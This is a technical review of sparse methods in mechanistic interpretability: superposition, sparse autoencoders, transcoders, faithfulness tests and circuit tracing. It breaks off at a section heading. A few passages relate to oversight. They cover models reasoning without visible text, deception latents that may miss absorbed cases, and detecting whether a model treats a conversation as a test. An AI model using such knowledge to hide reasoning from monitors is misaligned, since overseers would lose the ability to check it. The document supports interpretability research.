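# Sparse Activations and Sparse Computation as Targets for Mechanistic Interpretability

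## What can be made sparse in a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the numbers and operations inside a trained neural network produce its outputs. Developers design a network's training process but not the procedures it learns, which are encoded in millions or billions of numerical weights that training adjusts a little at a time. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the usual approach as reverse engineering, in which researchers split the network into simpler parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does and how the parts interact, and then test it. By the paper's standard, someone understands a network if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

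A description of a network is sparse if only a few of its parts matter on any one input, even when the full list of parts is very long. A person can check an explanation with ten parts but not one with ten thousand, so almost every method in the field rewrites some piece of the network so that few parts matter at once. The methods differ in which piece they rewrite and what they count when measuring sparsity.

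### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It first converts each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets later layers use what earlier layers added.

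Two kinds of layer alternate. An attention layer consists of several heads, and each head moves information from one token position to another. In "the trophy did not fit because it was too big", a head could copy information about the trophy to the position of "it". An MLP layer (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the residual vector by a matrix of input weights, which yields one number per neuron, and applies a nonlinear function to each of those numbers. A matrix of output weights then turns the results back into a vector the size of the residual stream. A simple and common nonlinearity is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. With it, and leaving out constant terms, the whole layer is

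output = B · ReLU(A · x)

where x is the residual vector, A holds the input weights and B the output weights.

An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one. Those neurons can pass information to the equally many neurons above only through the residual stream.

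The residual stream also has no natural axes. If we rotated it and every matrix that touches it, the model would behave exactly as before, so there is no reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything. There is some reason to expect individual neurons to be meaningful, because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately, so they were the obvious first candidates for meaningful parts.

### Single neurons and superposition

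Some neurons have an obvious meaning, such as those in image models that detect curves. Many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things with no apparent connection. The best-known example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. In one, a rater scored the neurons of a small language model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0 because the rater could form no hypothesis about it. In the other, an automated project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

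*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists two discouragements besides polysemantic neurons: the way a model represents a concept seemed to change from layer to layer, and facts seemed to be spread across many neurons.

The leading explanation was superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. Each feature can therefore have its own direction if the directions overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, others look faintly active too.

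*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) shows this in a tiny network that had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

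*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a still smaller example to show why rarity matters. A single number h stores two features, each either 0 or 1, as the first minus the second. If h is 1, the first feature is present; if it is −1, the second is; if it is 0, neither is. This fails only when both are present, because h is then also 0. If each feature appears independently on 1% of inputs, both appear together on one input in ten thousand. Recovering the features requires a nonlinear function of h, such as ReLU(h) for the first and ReLU(−h) for the second. A linear function, which can only scale and shift h, explains at most half of the variance of either feature, however rare they are.

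If networks do this, a neuron is the wrong unit of analysis, and the analyst has to recover the hidden directions first. But polysemantic neurons do not imply that features overlap. Shi and colleagues point out that two features at right angles to each other, rotated 45 degrees from the neurons, make both neurons polysemantic even though the features don't overlap and no information is lost.

Some researchers now dispute the pessimism about neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped to produce the early evidence, argues that the field misread it. He estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap, at the AI company Anthropic, studied what neurons add to the residual stream, whereas most earlier work studied what activates them. They found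 that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Most of the methods that follow are still based on the older view, and their design is hard to understand without it.

### The Jacobian

Several of these methods rely on a piece of calculus. For a function with several inputs and several outputs, the Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives: the entry in row i and column j gives the rate at which output i changes when input j changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. Suppose the first output is 3 times the first input, and the second output is the product of both inputs. At the inputs 2 and 5 the Jacobian is

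| | first input | second input |
|--|--|--|
| first output | 3 | 0 |
| second output | 5 | 2 |

The zero means that the first output does not depend on the second input. The 5 and the 2 would be different at another point, because the Jacobian of a nonlinear function varies with the input.

The Jacobian of a ReLU layer is a sum over its active neurons, each of which contributes the outer product of its output weights and its input weights. Inactive neurons contribute nothing. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, takes this as a reason to regard the Jacobian as close to the layer's mechanism, and in one respect closer than the raw weights. Reordering the neurons, or doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights, changes the weights but not the Jacobian or what the layer computes. However, the Jacobian is a local measure. A neuron just below its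 threshold contributes zero, even though a slightly larger input would activate it.

### Four things to make sparse

Most work so far has gone into describing activation vectors. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs an activation vector from a few active units, called latents, out of a dictionary of many thousands. If the latents match the model's features, the active ones give a short list of what the vector contains at that point in the network, but they don't show how the network computed it.

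Another method is to replace an MLP layer with a transcoder, a much wider layer trained to predict the MLP layer's output from the same input while keeping few of its own hidden units active. The analyst then studies the transcoder, which has few enough active units to trace, in place of the original layer.

Another approach keeps the MLP layer in place and makes the dependencies across it sparse. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson et al., 2025) puts one SAE on the layer's input and another on its output, and penalises the entries of the Jacobian between the two sets of latents to encourage each output latent to depend on only a few input latents.

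The last option is the weights. Weight decomposition splits the model's matrices into many simple pieces, called parameter subcomponents, that add up to the original matrices. It looks for a split in which each input needs only a few subcomponents. Only a selection of the model's own parts then stands in for the full model on each input.

Researchers disagree about where transcoders belong in this scheme. Olah describes their arrival in 2024 as a radical change that he underappreciated at the time, because the field went from modelling representation to modelling computation: a transcoder has to perform the layer's computation itself. Farnik and colleagues note that a transcoder's input and output are both dense vectors, and that it in essence sparsifies "the MLP hidden states". An active latent therefore indicates that the layer is doing some computation related to a concept, but not which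 few input features produced which output feature. Both descriptions are accurate, since a transcoder is trained to reproduce a computation, while the sparsity penalty applies to the activations of its hidden units and does not limit how many features each unit draws on.

### Sixteen connections or four

A small example shows the difference between sparse activations and sparse computation. Suppose a layer has an SAE on either side, each with thousands of latents. On some input, four latents are active before the layer (a1 to a4, each with the value 1) and four are active after it (b1 to b4, each with the value 2). Any of a1 to a4 might affect any of b1 to b4, so there are 16 possible connections.

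In one version of the layer, all 16 matter. Each row gives the weights by which the layer multiplies the input latents before adding them up:

| | a1 | a2 | a3 | a4 | sum |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| b1 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| b2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| b3 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| b4 | 1 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 2 |

In another version, four do:

| | a1 | a2 | a3 | a4 | sum |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| b1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
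| b2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| b3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| b4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Both layers are linear on these latents, so their weight tables are also their Jacobians. All eight activations are the same in both cases, so any measure of activation sparsity gives the same score. In the second layer, reducing a3 from 1 to 0.5 lowers b1 from 2 to 1 and changes nothing else, as the table shows directly, since b1 comes from a3. In the first layer, the same reduction raises b3 and lowers the other three outputs, and explaining any one output means adding up four contributions, some of which cancel.

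Real cases are larger. Farnik and colleagues keep 32 latents active on each side of a single layer, which makes 1,024 possible connections per token. They argue that training two ordinary SAEs separately does nothing to discourage this dense pattern. *SCALAR* (2025), a benchmark on small language models, measures the density after training. It links the latents of an earlier SAE to those of a later one in a graph and ranks the links by how strongly each earlier latent influences each later one. It then cuts links. For a given later latent, it sets the earlier latents no longer linked to it to zero, runs the part of the model between the two SAEs, and recomputes the later latent.

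Better dictionaries would not remove the difficulty altogether. A virtual weight is the strength of the direct link between units in two different layers, computed by multiplying the output weights of the earlier unit by the input weights of the later one. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) observe in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even a perfect set of features would have to pass through the same low-dimensional residual stream. Their directions would overlap there, so two features that never interact on real text could have a large virtual weight between them. An analyst reading the weights would then see a connection that the model does not use. This is one reason for decomposing the weights directly.

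### Mechanistic faithfulness

A short, readable account of a network can still be wrong about it. Two computer programs may return the same sorted list although one swaps neighbouring items over and over and the other splits the list and merges the halves. Olah uses sorting to explain the worry about transcoders and other sparse substitutes, which might reproduce a layer's outputs by some different route. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation uses the same mechanism as the model, and not only the same outputs. Researchers test for it in three main ways:

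- Matching outputs: on the same input, the substitute gives nearly the same output as the original.
- Matching responses to small changes: a slight change to the input moves both outputs in the same way, so their Jacobians agree.
- Surviving ablation: removing the parts that the explanation counts as unimportant leaves the output as it was.

The output test is the easiest to run but provides the weakest evidence. In Shi and colleagues' scale of claims about features, a substitute that preserves a model's behaviour counts as functional substitution, which is separate from mechanistic faithfulness. To be mechanistically faithful, an account must predict what would happen, inside the model and in its behaviour, under changes not used to fit it. The other two tests come closer to establishing this, but they too cover only the inputs and removals that someone has tried.

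Untested inputs matter most to an overseer, who must judge whether a model is safe to use. Suppose a network doubles any number it receives, and a substitute stores the right answers for 1 to 100 in a table. The two agree on those hundred inputs, but the table has no entry for 101. Deployed models constantly receive untested inputs, in prompts from strangers, long tasks that no test reproduced and deliberate attacks. Olah is particularly concerned that a substitute with a different mechanism may generalise differently on such inputs.

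Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a growing worry at Anthropic that overseers will catch fewer problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, because more of the thinking happens without appearing in the text. The company found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. If overseers rely instead on an account of the model's internals, and that account is unfaithful, its errors will tend to show up on inputs where nobody has yet compared it with the model.

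## Sparse autoencoders and sparse descriptions of activations

An analyst trains a sparse autoencoder on activation vectors recorded from a finished model, whose own weights stay fixed. The SAE has two parts. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer vector z, with one number per latent and most of the numbers zero. Its decoder turns z back into an approximation of x, written x̂. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, start from this basic version:

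z = ReLU(E · (x − b) + c)

x̂ = D · z + b

E and D are the weight matrices of the encoder and decoder, and b and c are learned bias vectors. Each latent has a row of E, which determines which inputs activate it, and a column of D, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Ideally, the columns of D are the feature directions that the layer represents in superposition.

### Forcing sparsity

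With thousands of latents to spare, an SAE could reproduce x by using all of them at once, and nobody would learn anything. The training loss therefore includes a price for activity:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (z₁ + z₂ + … )

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of all the latents' activations, multiplied by a constant λ that the analyst chooses. Training usually keeps every column of D at length one, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty just by making the columns longer and the activations smaller.

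The analyst wants to lower L0, the number of active latents. But L0 changes in jumps, which gives training no gradient to follow, so training penalizes L1 instead. If a latent's correct activation is a, its actual activation is z, and nothing else is active, the loss is (a − z)² + λz. This is lowest at z = a − λ/2, so the penalty makes every active latent too weak. The L1 penalty is also the same for some descriptions that an analyst would want to tell apart. Potts (2026), in *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of annotated song lyrics about the field, notes that a concept can be in one latent or spread over several with the same total penalty.

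Gao and colleagues replace the penalty with a top-k rule. The encoder keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is just the squared error. This lets the analyst set L0 directly and removes the shrinkage. In their tests, top-k SAEs had lower reconstruction error than ReLU SAEs at the same L0, and the gap grew with the size of the SAE. Two common later variants are BatchTopK, which picks the largest activations across a whole batch so that some inputs can use more latents than others, and JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold.

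### From a one-layer model to GPT-4

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) argued early on that SAE latents are interpretable. The Anthropic team trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. In the 4,096-latent dictionary they studied most closely, individual latents responded to DNA sequences, Hebrew script or base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. In a blind rating of interpretability, the median sample of latent activity scored 12 out of 14, compared with 0 for the median neuron. When the researchers held a latent at a high value, the model wrote the matching kind of text.

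Others soon scaled the method up. Anthropic trained an SAE with 34 million latents on its Claude 3 Sonnet model, but only 12 million of them activated at all over 10 million tokens; the rest were dead. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, reduced the share of dead latents to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents. They trained it on GPT-4's residual stream activations for 40 billion tokens, taken from a layer five sixths of the way through the network.

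To measure how much of GPT-4 those latents captured, the researchers ran the model's remaining layers on x̂ instead of x and tested how well the model still predicted text. Researchers had usually judged the damage from this substitution by comparing it with the effect of setting the activations to zero. Bricken and colleagues used that comparison to report that their SAE preserved 79% of the MLP layer's contribution. The GPT-4 SAE scored 98.2% on the same measure, but this overstates its quality, because zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor substitute scores well.

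Gao and colleagues therefore proposed measuring an SAE by how much pretraining compute it would take to train a model with the same loss as the original model with the SAE inserted. They could estimate this because a language model's loss falls predictably as pretraining compute increases. GPT-4 with the SAE inserted had the loss of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The last 90% of compute reduces loss by a fairly small amount, so this result does not mean that the SAE missed nine tenths of what GPT-4 had learned. It is still a large setback for a substitution at a single layer, and an account of the whole model would need many such substitutions. Adding latents helps only up to a point. The error curves fitted better when Gao and colleagues included a floor that no number of latents would remove.

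### Feature splitting and feature absorption

A larger dictionary adds latents for things that a smaller one missed, and it also divides existing latents into narrower ones, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. Their SAE with 512 latents had one for base64. The SAE with 4,096 had three: one mostly for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The SAE with 16,384 had many more. The split showed the researchers a difference between kinds of base64 that they had not thought to look for.

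Splitting follows from the training objective, which rewards using fewer active latents. An SAE can describe a base64 digit with two general latents, one for base64 and one for digits, or with a single latent for base64 digits. The single latent is sparser, so the objective favours it if the dictionary has room. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes the limiting case, in which the dictionary grows without bound and every input in the dataset gets its own latent. Such an SAE would reconstruct perfectly with one active latent per input, but it would explain nothing. An SAE can therefore improve on both reconstruction and sparsity without giving a better description of the activations.

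Split latents are easy to recognise, but *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a problem that is much harder to see. In an SAE for Google's open model Gemma-2-2B, latent 6510 seems to detect tokens that start with S. It activates on most of them, but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", activates there instead. Its decoder direction contains about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510's does, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount. Ablating latent 1085 harmed the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than ablating any other latent did. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from latent 1085, ablating the latent no longer had a significant effect.

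The sparsity penalty produces this whenever one feature implies another. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions of length one, at right angles, and the activation vector for "short" is their sum. Two dictionaries reconstruct it exactly:

| | active latents | L0 | L1 |
|--|--|--|--|
| separate latents | "starts with S" at 1, "short" at 1 | 2 | 2 |
| absorbed | "short, starting with S" at 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |

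The absorbed version is sparser by either count, and the "starts with S" latent works as before on other words. In a toy SAE with four features, Chanin and colleagues recovered the features perfectly when they occurred independently. When they changed the data so that one feature appeared only together with another, absorption appeared. They then found it in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate it. This is a problem for safety because an overseer watching a latent labelled "deception" could miss exactly those forms of deception that are common enough to have their own latents.

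The same kind of penalty can also work in the opposite direction, with a general latent replacing specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, who use the word absorption for this case, calculate when it pays. Let each fruit's direction be a shared "fruit" direction plus a part of its own with length α, and let λ be the price per active latent. If k fruits are present, k separate latents reconstruct the vector exactly and cost λk. One "fruit" latent costs only λ, but it loses the individual parts, for an error of α²k. The single latent is therefore cheaper when

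λ > α² · k / (k − 1)

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two fruits and 0.33 for four. The latents a dictionary learns therefore depend on λ and on how often related things appear together in the text, as well as on how the model represents them.

Researchers have tried to build the hierarchy into the SAE instead. Matryoshka SAEs train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, so that the innermost latents have to be general. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) adds constraints on how parent and child latents activate and on what they reconstruct. It reports many more correct parent–child pairs than earlier SAEs, with similar results on standard benchmarks.

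### What automated interpretability scores measure

People cannot inspect millions of latents by hand, so researchers use language models to explain them. One model reads excerpts of text on which a latent activates and writes a short explanation. To test the explanation, a model uses it to predict the latent's behaviour on other excerpts. In the detection task, it decides which excerpts activate the latent. In the fuzzing task, some tokens in the excerpts are highlighted, and it decides whether they are the ones that activate the latent. Researchers often summarise the results with the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen correct case above a randomly chosen incorrect one. The AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

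A latent can score well and still not match its explanation. Quirke and colleagues examined a latent with perfect detection and fuzzing scores, taken from a transcoder on a small language model. Its explanation was about the word "search" and related words, but it did not activate on several clear instances of them. The tests missed this because they drew their negative examples at random, and random text seldom contains near misses. Absorption leaves similar gaps. The scores were also a poor guide to what the model used. When Quirke and colleagues ablated groups of latents, low-scoring groups caused about as much damage as high-scoring ones, except for two groups near the very top.

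Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, a paper they revised in January 2026, tried a more basic check. They trained top-k SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models, a family of open language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Alongside each trained model they ran three versions that had learned little or nothing:

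- the model's initial weights, before any training;
- random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens at the input, left in place.

As a control, they also ran the trained model with fresh noise in place of each token's vector, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared. For each SAE, they sampled 100 latents and used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to explain and test them.

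On the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped. Heap and colleagues show the comparison as curves, but Papernotes' summary of the paper gives AUROCs of 0.79 for the trained model, 0.87 to 0.88 for the three random ones and 0.50 for the control. The individual latents that Heap and colleagues print are broadly consistent with this, with scores from 0.63 to 0.99 for the trained model and close to 0.5 for the control. In the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one, and the gap narrowed as the models grew.

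The likely reason is that a random network still receives real text, which is already sparse because each word has a consistent vector and most words are rare. If x is a sum of a few feature directions, then multiplying x by a random matrix gives a sum of the same few features along new directions, which an SAE can find just as well. The latents from the random models included ones for "trainers", "papers" and "tasks". Single-word latents like these are the easiest to explain, and they get high scores even though the network's weights are random. They disappear only in the control, which destroys the link between words and vectors.

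A good average score is therefore no evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. Heap and colleagues state that their result does not rule out SAEs finding more in trained models than in random ones, and they found a difference when they measured how widely each latent's activity spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased with depth, and some latents responded to many different tokens and still had accurate explanations, whereas most latents in random models responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. Bricken and colleagues had similarly found many single-word latents, and others they could not interpret, after shuffling the weights of their one-layer model in 2023. Farnik and colleagues also report that the connections between latents differ between trained and random models.

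Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the model. They fixed parts of it at random values, or let each decoder direction move only a limited distance from its random start, and trained the rest on Gemma-2-2B. These constrained SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of targeted edits to the model. However, the limit on movement is fairly loose. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its start, but in a space of thousands of dimensions it can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any feature.

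Their test on artificial data is harder to dismiss because the true features were known. They embedded 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with frequencies that varied widely, as they do in language. Four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, while the top-k SAE recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, the top-k SAE found nearly all of them and the other three found almost none. An SAE can thus reconstruct its input well even when its dictionary is largely wrong, and it is most likely to miss rare features, which may matter most to someone looking for unusual behaviour.

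### Why two lists of latents do not make a circuit

Even if the latents were right, SAEs on either side of an MLP layer would not show how the input latents connect to the output latents, because the layer's response to one latent depends on what else is active. Take a neuron that computes ReLU(a1 + a2 − 1) from two input latents and passes the result to an output latent b. Raising a1 from 0 to 1 raises b by 1 if a2 is 1, but leaves b unchanged if a2 is 0. No single number describes the connection from a1 to b, so the analyst has to measure it again on each input, through thousands of neurons.

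The activation vector is the reconstruction x̂ plus an error e, and both affect the later layers. If the analyst traces only the latents, the trace describes a damaged model, such as the GPT-4 whose performance fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Adding e to the diagram as a separate node restores the model's exact behaviour, but some of the influence then passes through a node that has no interpretation.

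Marks, Rager and colleagues accept this trade-off in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They train SAEs at many points in a model and treat every latent and error term as a node. For a behaviour such as choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, they compare pairs of prompts that differ only in the relevant word. They use gradients to estimate how much the model's preference would change if a node took its value from the other prompt, which avoids a separate run for every node. Nodes with a large effect go into the circuit, and a similar estimate for pairs of nodes determines the connections between them. People can then edit the model by changing nodes in the circuit. In one experiment, the researchers removed latents related to gender from a classifier meant to identify professions, and it generalised better.

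This identifies which latents matter for a behaviour. It explains less about how one latent produces the next, because each connection still passes through the original, unexplained MLP layer. The strength of each connection is also specific to the prompts used. Absorption makes these circuits harder to read. A spelling circuit would run through the "starts with S" latent for most words but a different latent for "short", although the model may be doing the same thing in both cases.

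End-to-end SAEs, which Braun, Taylor and colleagues introduced in 2024, address the error instead. Ordinary SAE training penalizes errors of the same size equally, even those that don't affect later layers. An end-to-end SAE is trained by running the rest of the model on its reconstruction and comparing the final predictions with the original ones, which favors latents that affect the output. It needs fewer active latents than an ordinary SAE to preserve the same share of the model's performance. But the reconstruction may lead to the right prediction through different computations in the later layers, so Braun and colleagues also trained a version to match the original activations in those layers. Neither version describes what an MLP layer does between two SAEs.

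### The case for describing contents only

Olah's distinction between modelling representation and modelling computation suggests that an SAE should perhaps be judged only on whether it correctly describes what an activation vector contains. An SAE reconstructs an activation vector x from x itself, so it does not describe how the model computed x. Knowing the contents is enough for some purposes, such as finding out whether a model represents the current conversation as a test. Bricken and colleagues offer some support for reading latents this way. Their SAE was trained without information about what happened after the MLP layer, yet the latents' effects on the model's output agreed with interpretations based on the inputs that activated them.

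The evidence is mixed even by this standard. The "starts with S" latent fails to activate on "short", regardless of how the model uses the information. It is also unclear whether there is only one correct list to find, since Potts points out that even a perfect reconstruction at a fixed sparsity would not determine the latents uniquely. An analyst who wants to know how one list turns into the next also needs a readable model of the layer in between, which an SAE was never meant to supply.

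## Transcoders and circuit tracing

A transcoder, the readable stand-in for an MLP layer, has an encoder and a decoder like those of an SAE. Two earlier papers had proposed the idea, but Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, were the first to study it in detail. With x as the input to the MLP layer, their transcoder computes

z = ReLU(E · x + c)

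ŷ = D · z + b

The training losses of an SAE and a transcoder differ in one place:

SAE loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (z₁ + z₂ + … )

transcoder loss = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ · (z₁ + z₂ + … )

A transcoder is trained to predict a layer's output from the layer's input, rather than to reconstruct the input. Each latent's encoder direction (its row of E) is therefore a vector in the layer's input space, and its decoder direction (its column of D) is a vector in the output space.

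### A fixed weight between two latents

Suppose an analyst puts transcoders in place of two MLP layers. In the earlier one, latent i has activation zᵢ and decoder direction dᵢ, so it adds the vector zᵢ · dᵢ to the residual stream. In the later one, latent j has encoder direction eⱼ, and its activation depends on the sum eⱼ · x + cⱼ. The residual stream x is a running total, so the sum splits into what latent i added and the rest:

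eⱼ · x + cⱼ = zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ) + everything else

Latent i thus contributes zᵢ(dᵢ · eⱼ) to latent j. The activation zᵢ changes with the input, while dᵢ · eⱼ is a virtual weight that is fixed after training. If the virtual weight is 0.5, latent i adds 2 to the sum when its activation is 4, and nothing when it is inactive.

When SAEs are trained on either side of an ordinary MLP layer, the strength of a connection between their latents changes with the input. In an example from Dunefsky and colleagues, a latent for Polish surnames helps activate a later latent on one prompt. The analyst can't tell from this whether English surnames would do the same, or whether Polish surnames would in another sentence. With transcoders, the direct weights between latents don't change with the input, so the analyst can read the weights from every earlier latent at once.

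To trace a circuit, the analyst picks a latent, ranks the earlier latents by their contributions to it, keeps the largest few, and repeats the procedure from each of them. Contributions from other token positions pass through attention heads, so the analyst multiplies each one by the attention weight its head gave that position on the prompt.

To test how much this could reveal, the researchers chose random latents in GPT-2 small, an old 12-layer language model, and tried to work out what activated them without seeing the text that did. For a first-layer latent, they could multiply the encoder direction by each token's embedding to see which tokens activate it directly. One latent in a later layer drew on first-layer latents for semicolons at the current position, and for surnames, years and an opening bracket earlier in the text. They guessed that it responds to semicolons between academic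 citations, and the passages that activated it most confirmed this.

### The greater-than circuit

Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small assigns more probability to two-digit endings above 37. Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced this behaviour in 2023 to several parts of the model, including neurons in MLP layer 10. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced that layer with a transcoder and ran the model on all 100 versions of the prompt, one for each two-digit year. They ranked the latents by how much their activations varied across the prompts, kept the top few and set the others to zero. They then did the same with the original neurons.

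A handful of latents recovered most of the model's performance, and with fewer than 24 units, latents did better than neurons. The three most variable latents each activated on years in a certain range and raised the scores of later years. Adding the 24th latent, which raised the scores of all years about equally, sharply reduced performance. Even the complete transcoder did not match the original layer, so this simple account only approximates what the layer does.

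### Comparing SAEs and transcoders on the same model

Easier circuit tracing would not be worth much if transcoders had less interpretable latents or worse reconstructions than SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues blindly rated 50 latents of each kind from the language model Pythia-410M and judged 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents interpretable. At the same L0, transcoders damaged the model's predictions no more than SAEs did, but the researchers had tuned the learning rate only for transcoders.

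Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, ran a broader comparison. They trained SAEs on MLP outputs, and transcoders on the same layers and the same 8 billion tokens of text. They also added a skip connection, a single matrix S that carries the input straight to the output:

ŷ = D · TopK(E · x + c) + S · x + b

With only 32 latents active, the sparse part of a transcoder can apply only a low-rank linear map on any one input, whereas an MLP layer's map usually has a much higher rank. The skip connection can supply part of what is missing. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model explained and tested about 500 latents from each dictionary. The results with 32 active latents were:

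| | fuzzing score, SAE | fuzzing score, skip transcoder | rise in model's loss, SAE | rise in model's loss, skip transcoder |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Pythia-160M | 74.6% | 86.4% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-410M | 78.4% | 89.5% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.2% | 85.7% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80.5% | 84.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

Detection scores followed the same pattern. Paulo and colleagues report figures for the plain transcoder only on Pythia-160M, where it scored 85.4% on fuzzing but raised the loss by 1.23%, more than the SAE did. With 64 active latents the gap was larger: the transcoder raised the loss by 1.46% and the SAE by 0.79%. On that model, nearly all of the gain in interpretability came from changing the target, and the gain in accuracy came from the skip connection. The skip connection's matrix S is dense and nobody has interpreted it, so part of the improvement in reconstruction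 comes from outside the interpretable latents.

The fuzzing scores should also be read with caution, since Heap and colleagues found that SAEs on random networks can score as well as those on trained ones. The higher scores show that transcoder latents are easier to describe, but not that the model uses them. Feature absorption was about as common in transcoders as in SAEs, as one would expect when both use the same sparsity rule.

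### Latents that write to several layers

Models often repeat a piece of information over many layers, partly because the residual stream tends to grow and the information would otherwise become small relative to the rest of it. If each layer has its own transcoder, each of these transcoders needs its own latent for the repeated information. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the path traced through an 18-layer research model at Anthropic contained seven consecutive latents that all represented Copenhagen.

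Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, avoid these repetitions with a cross-layer transcoder. A latent still reads the residual stream at one layer, but it has a separate decoder direction for that layer and for every later one. The predicted output of MLP layer 3, for example, is

ŷ₃ = D₁→₃ · a₁ + D₂→₃ · a₂ + D₃→₃ · a₃

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the latent activations at the first three layers and D₁→₃ holds the decoder directions from layer 1 to layer 3. All layers train together on the sum of their reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty. The penalty on a latent rises with its activation and then levels off, so it comes closer to counting active latents than the L1 penalty does.

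In the Copenhagen example, the chain shrank to latents in the first layer. Paths from the input tokens to the output averaged 2.3 in length with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. In the graph from separate transcoders, Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent, after which the two groups kept reinforcing each other. The cross-layer transcoder's graph omits this interaction, which may also occur in the original model.

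The largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents, with 88 active per token and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, had 30 million latents, with an average of 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

### Building an attribution graph

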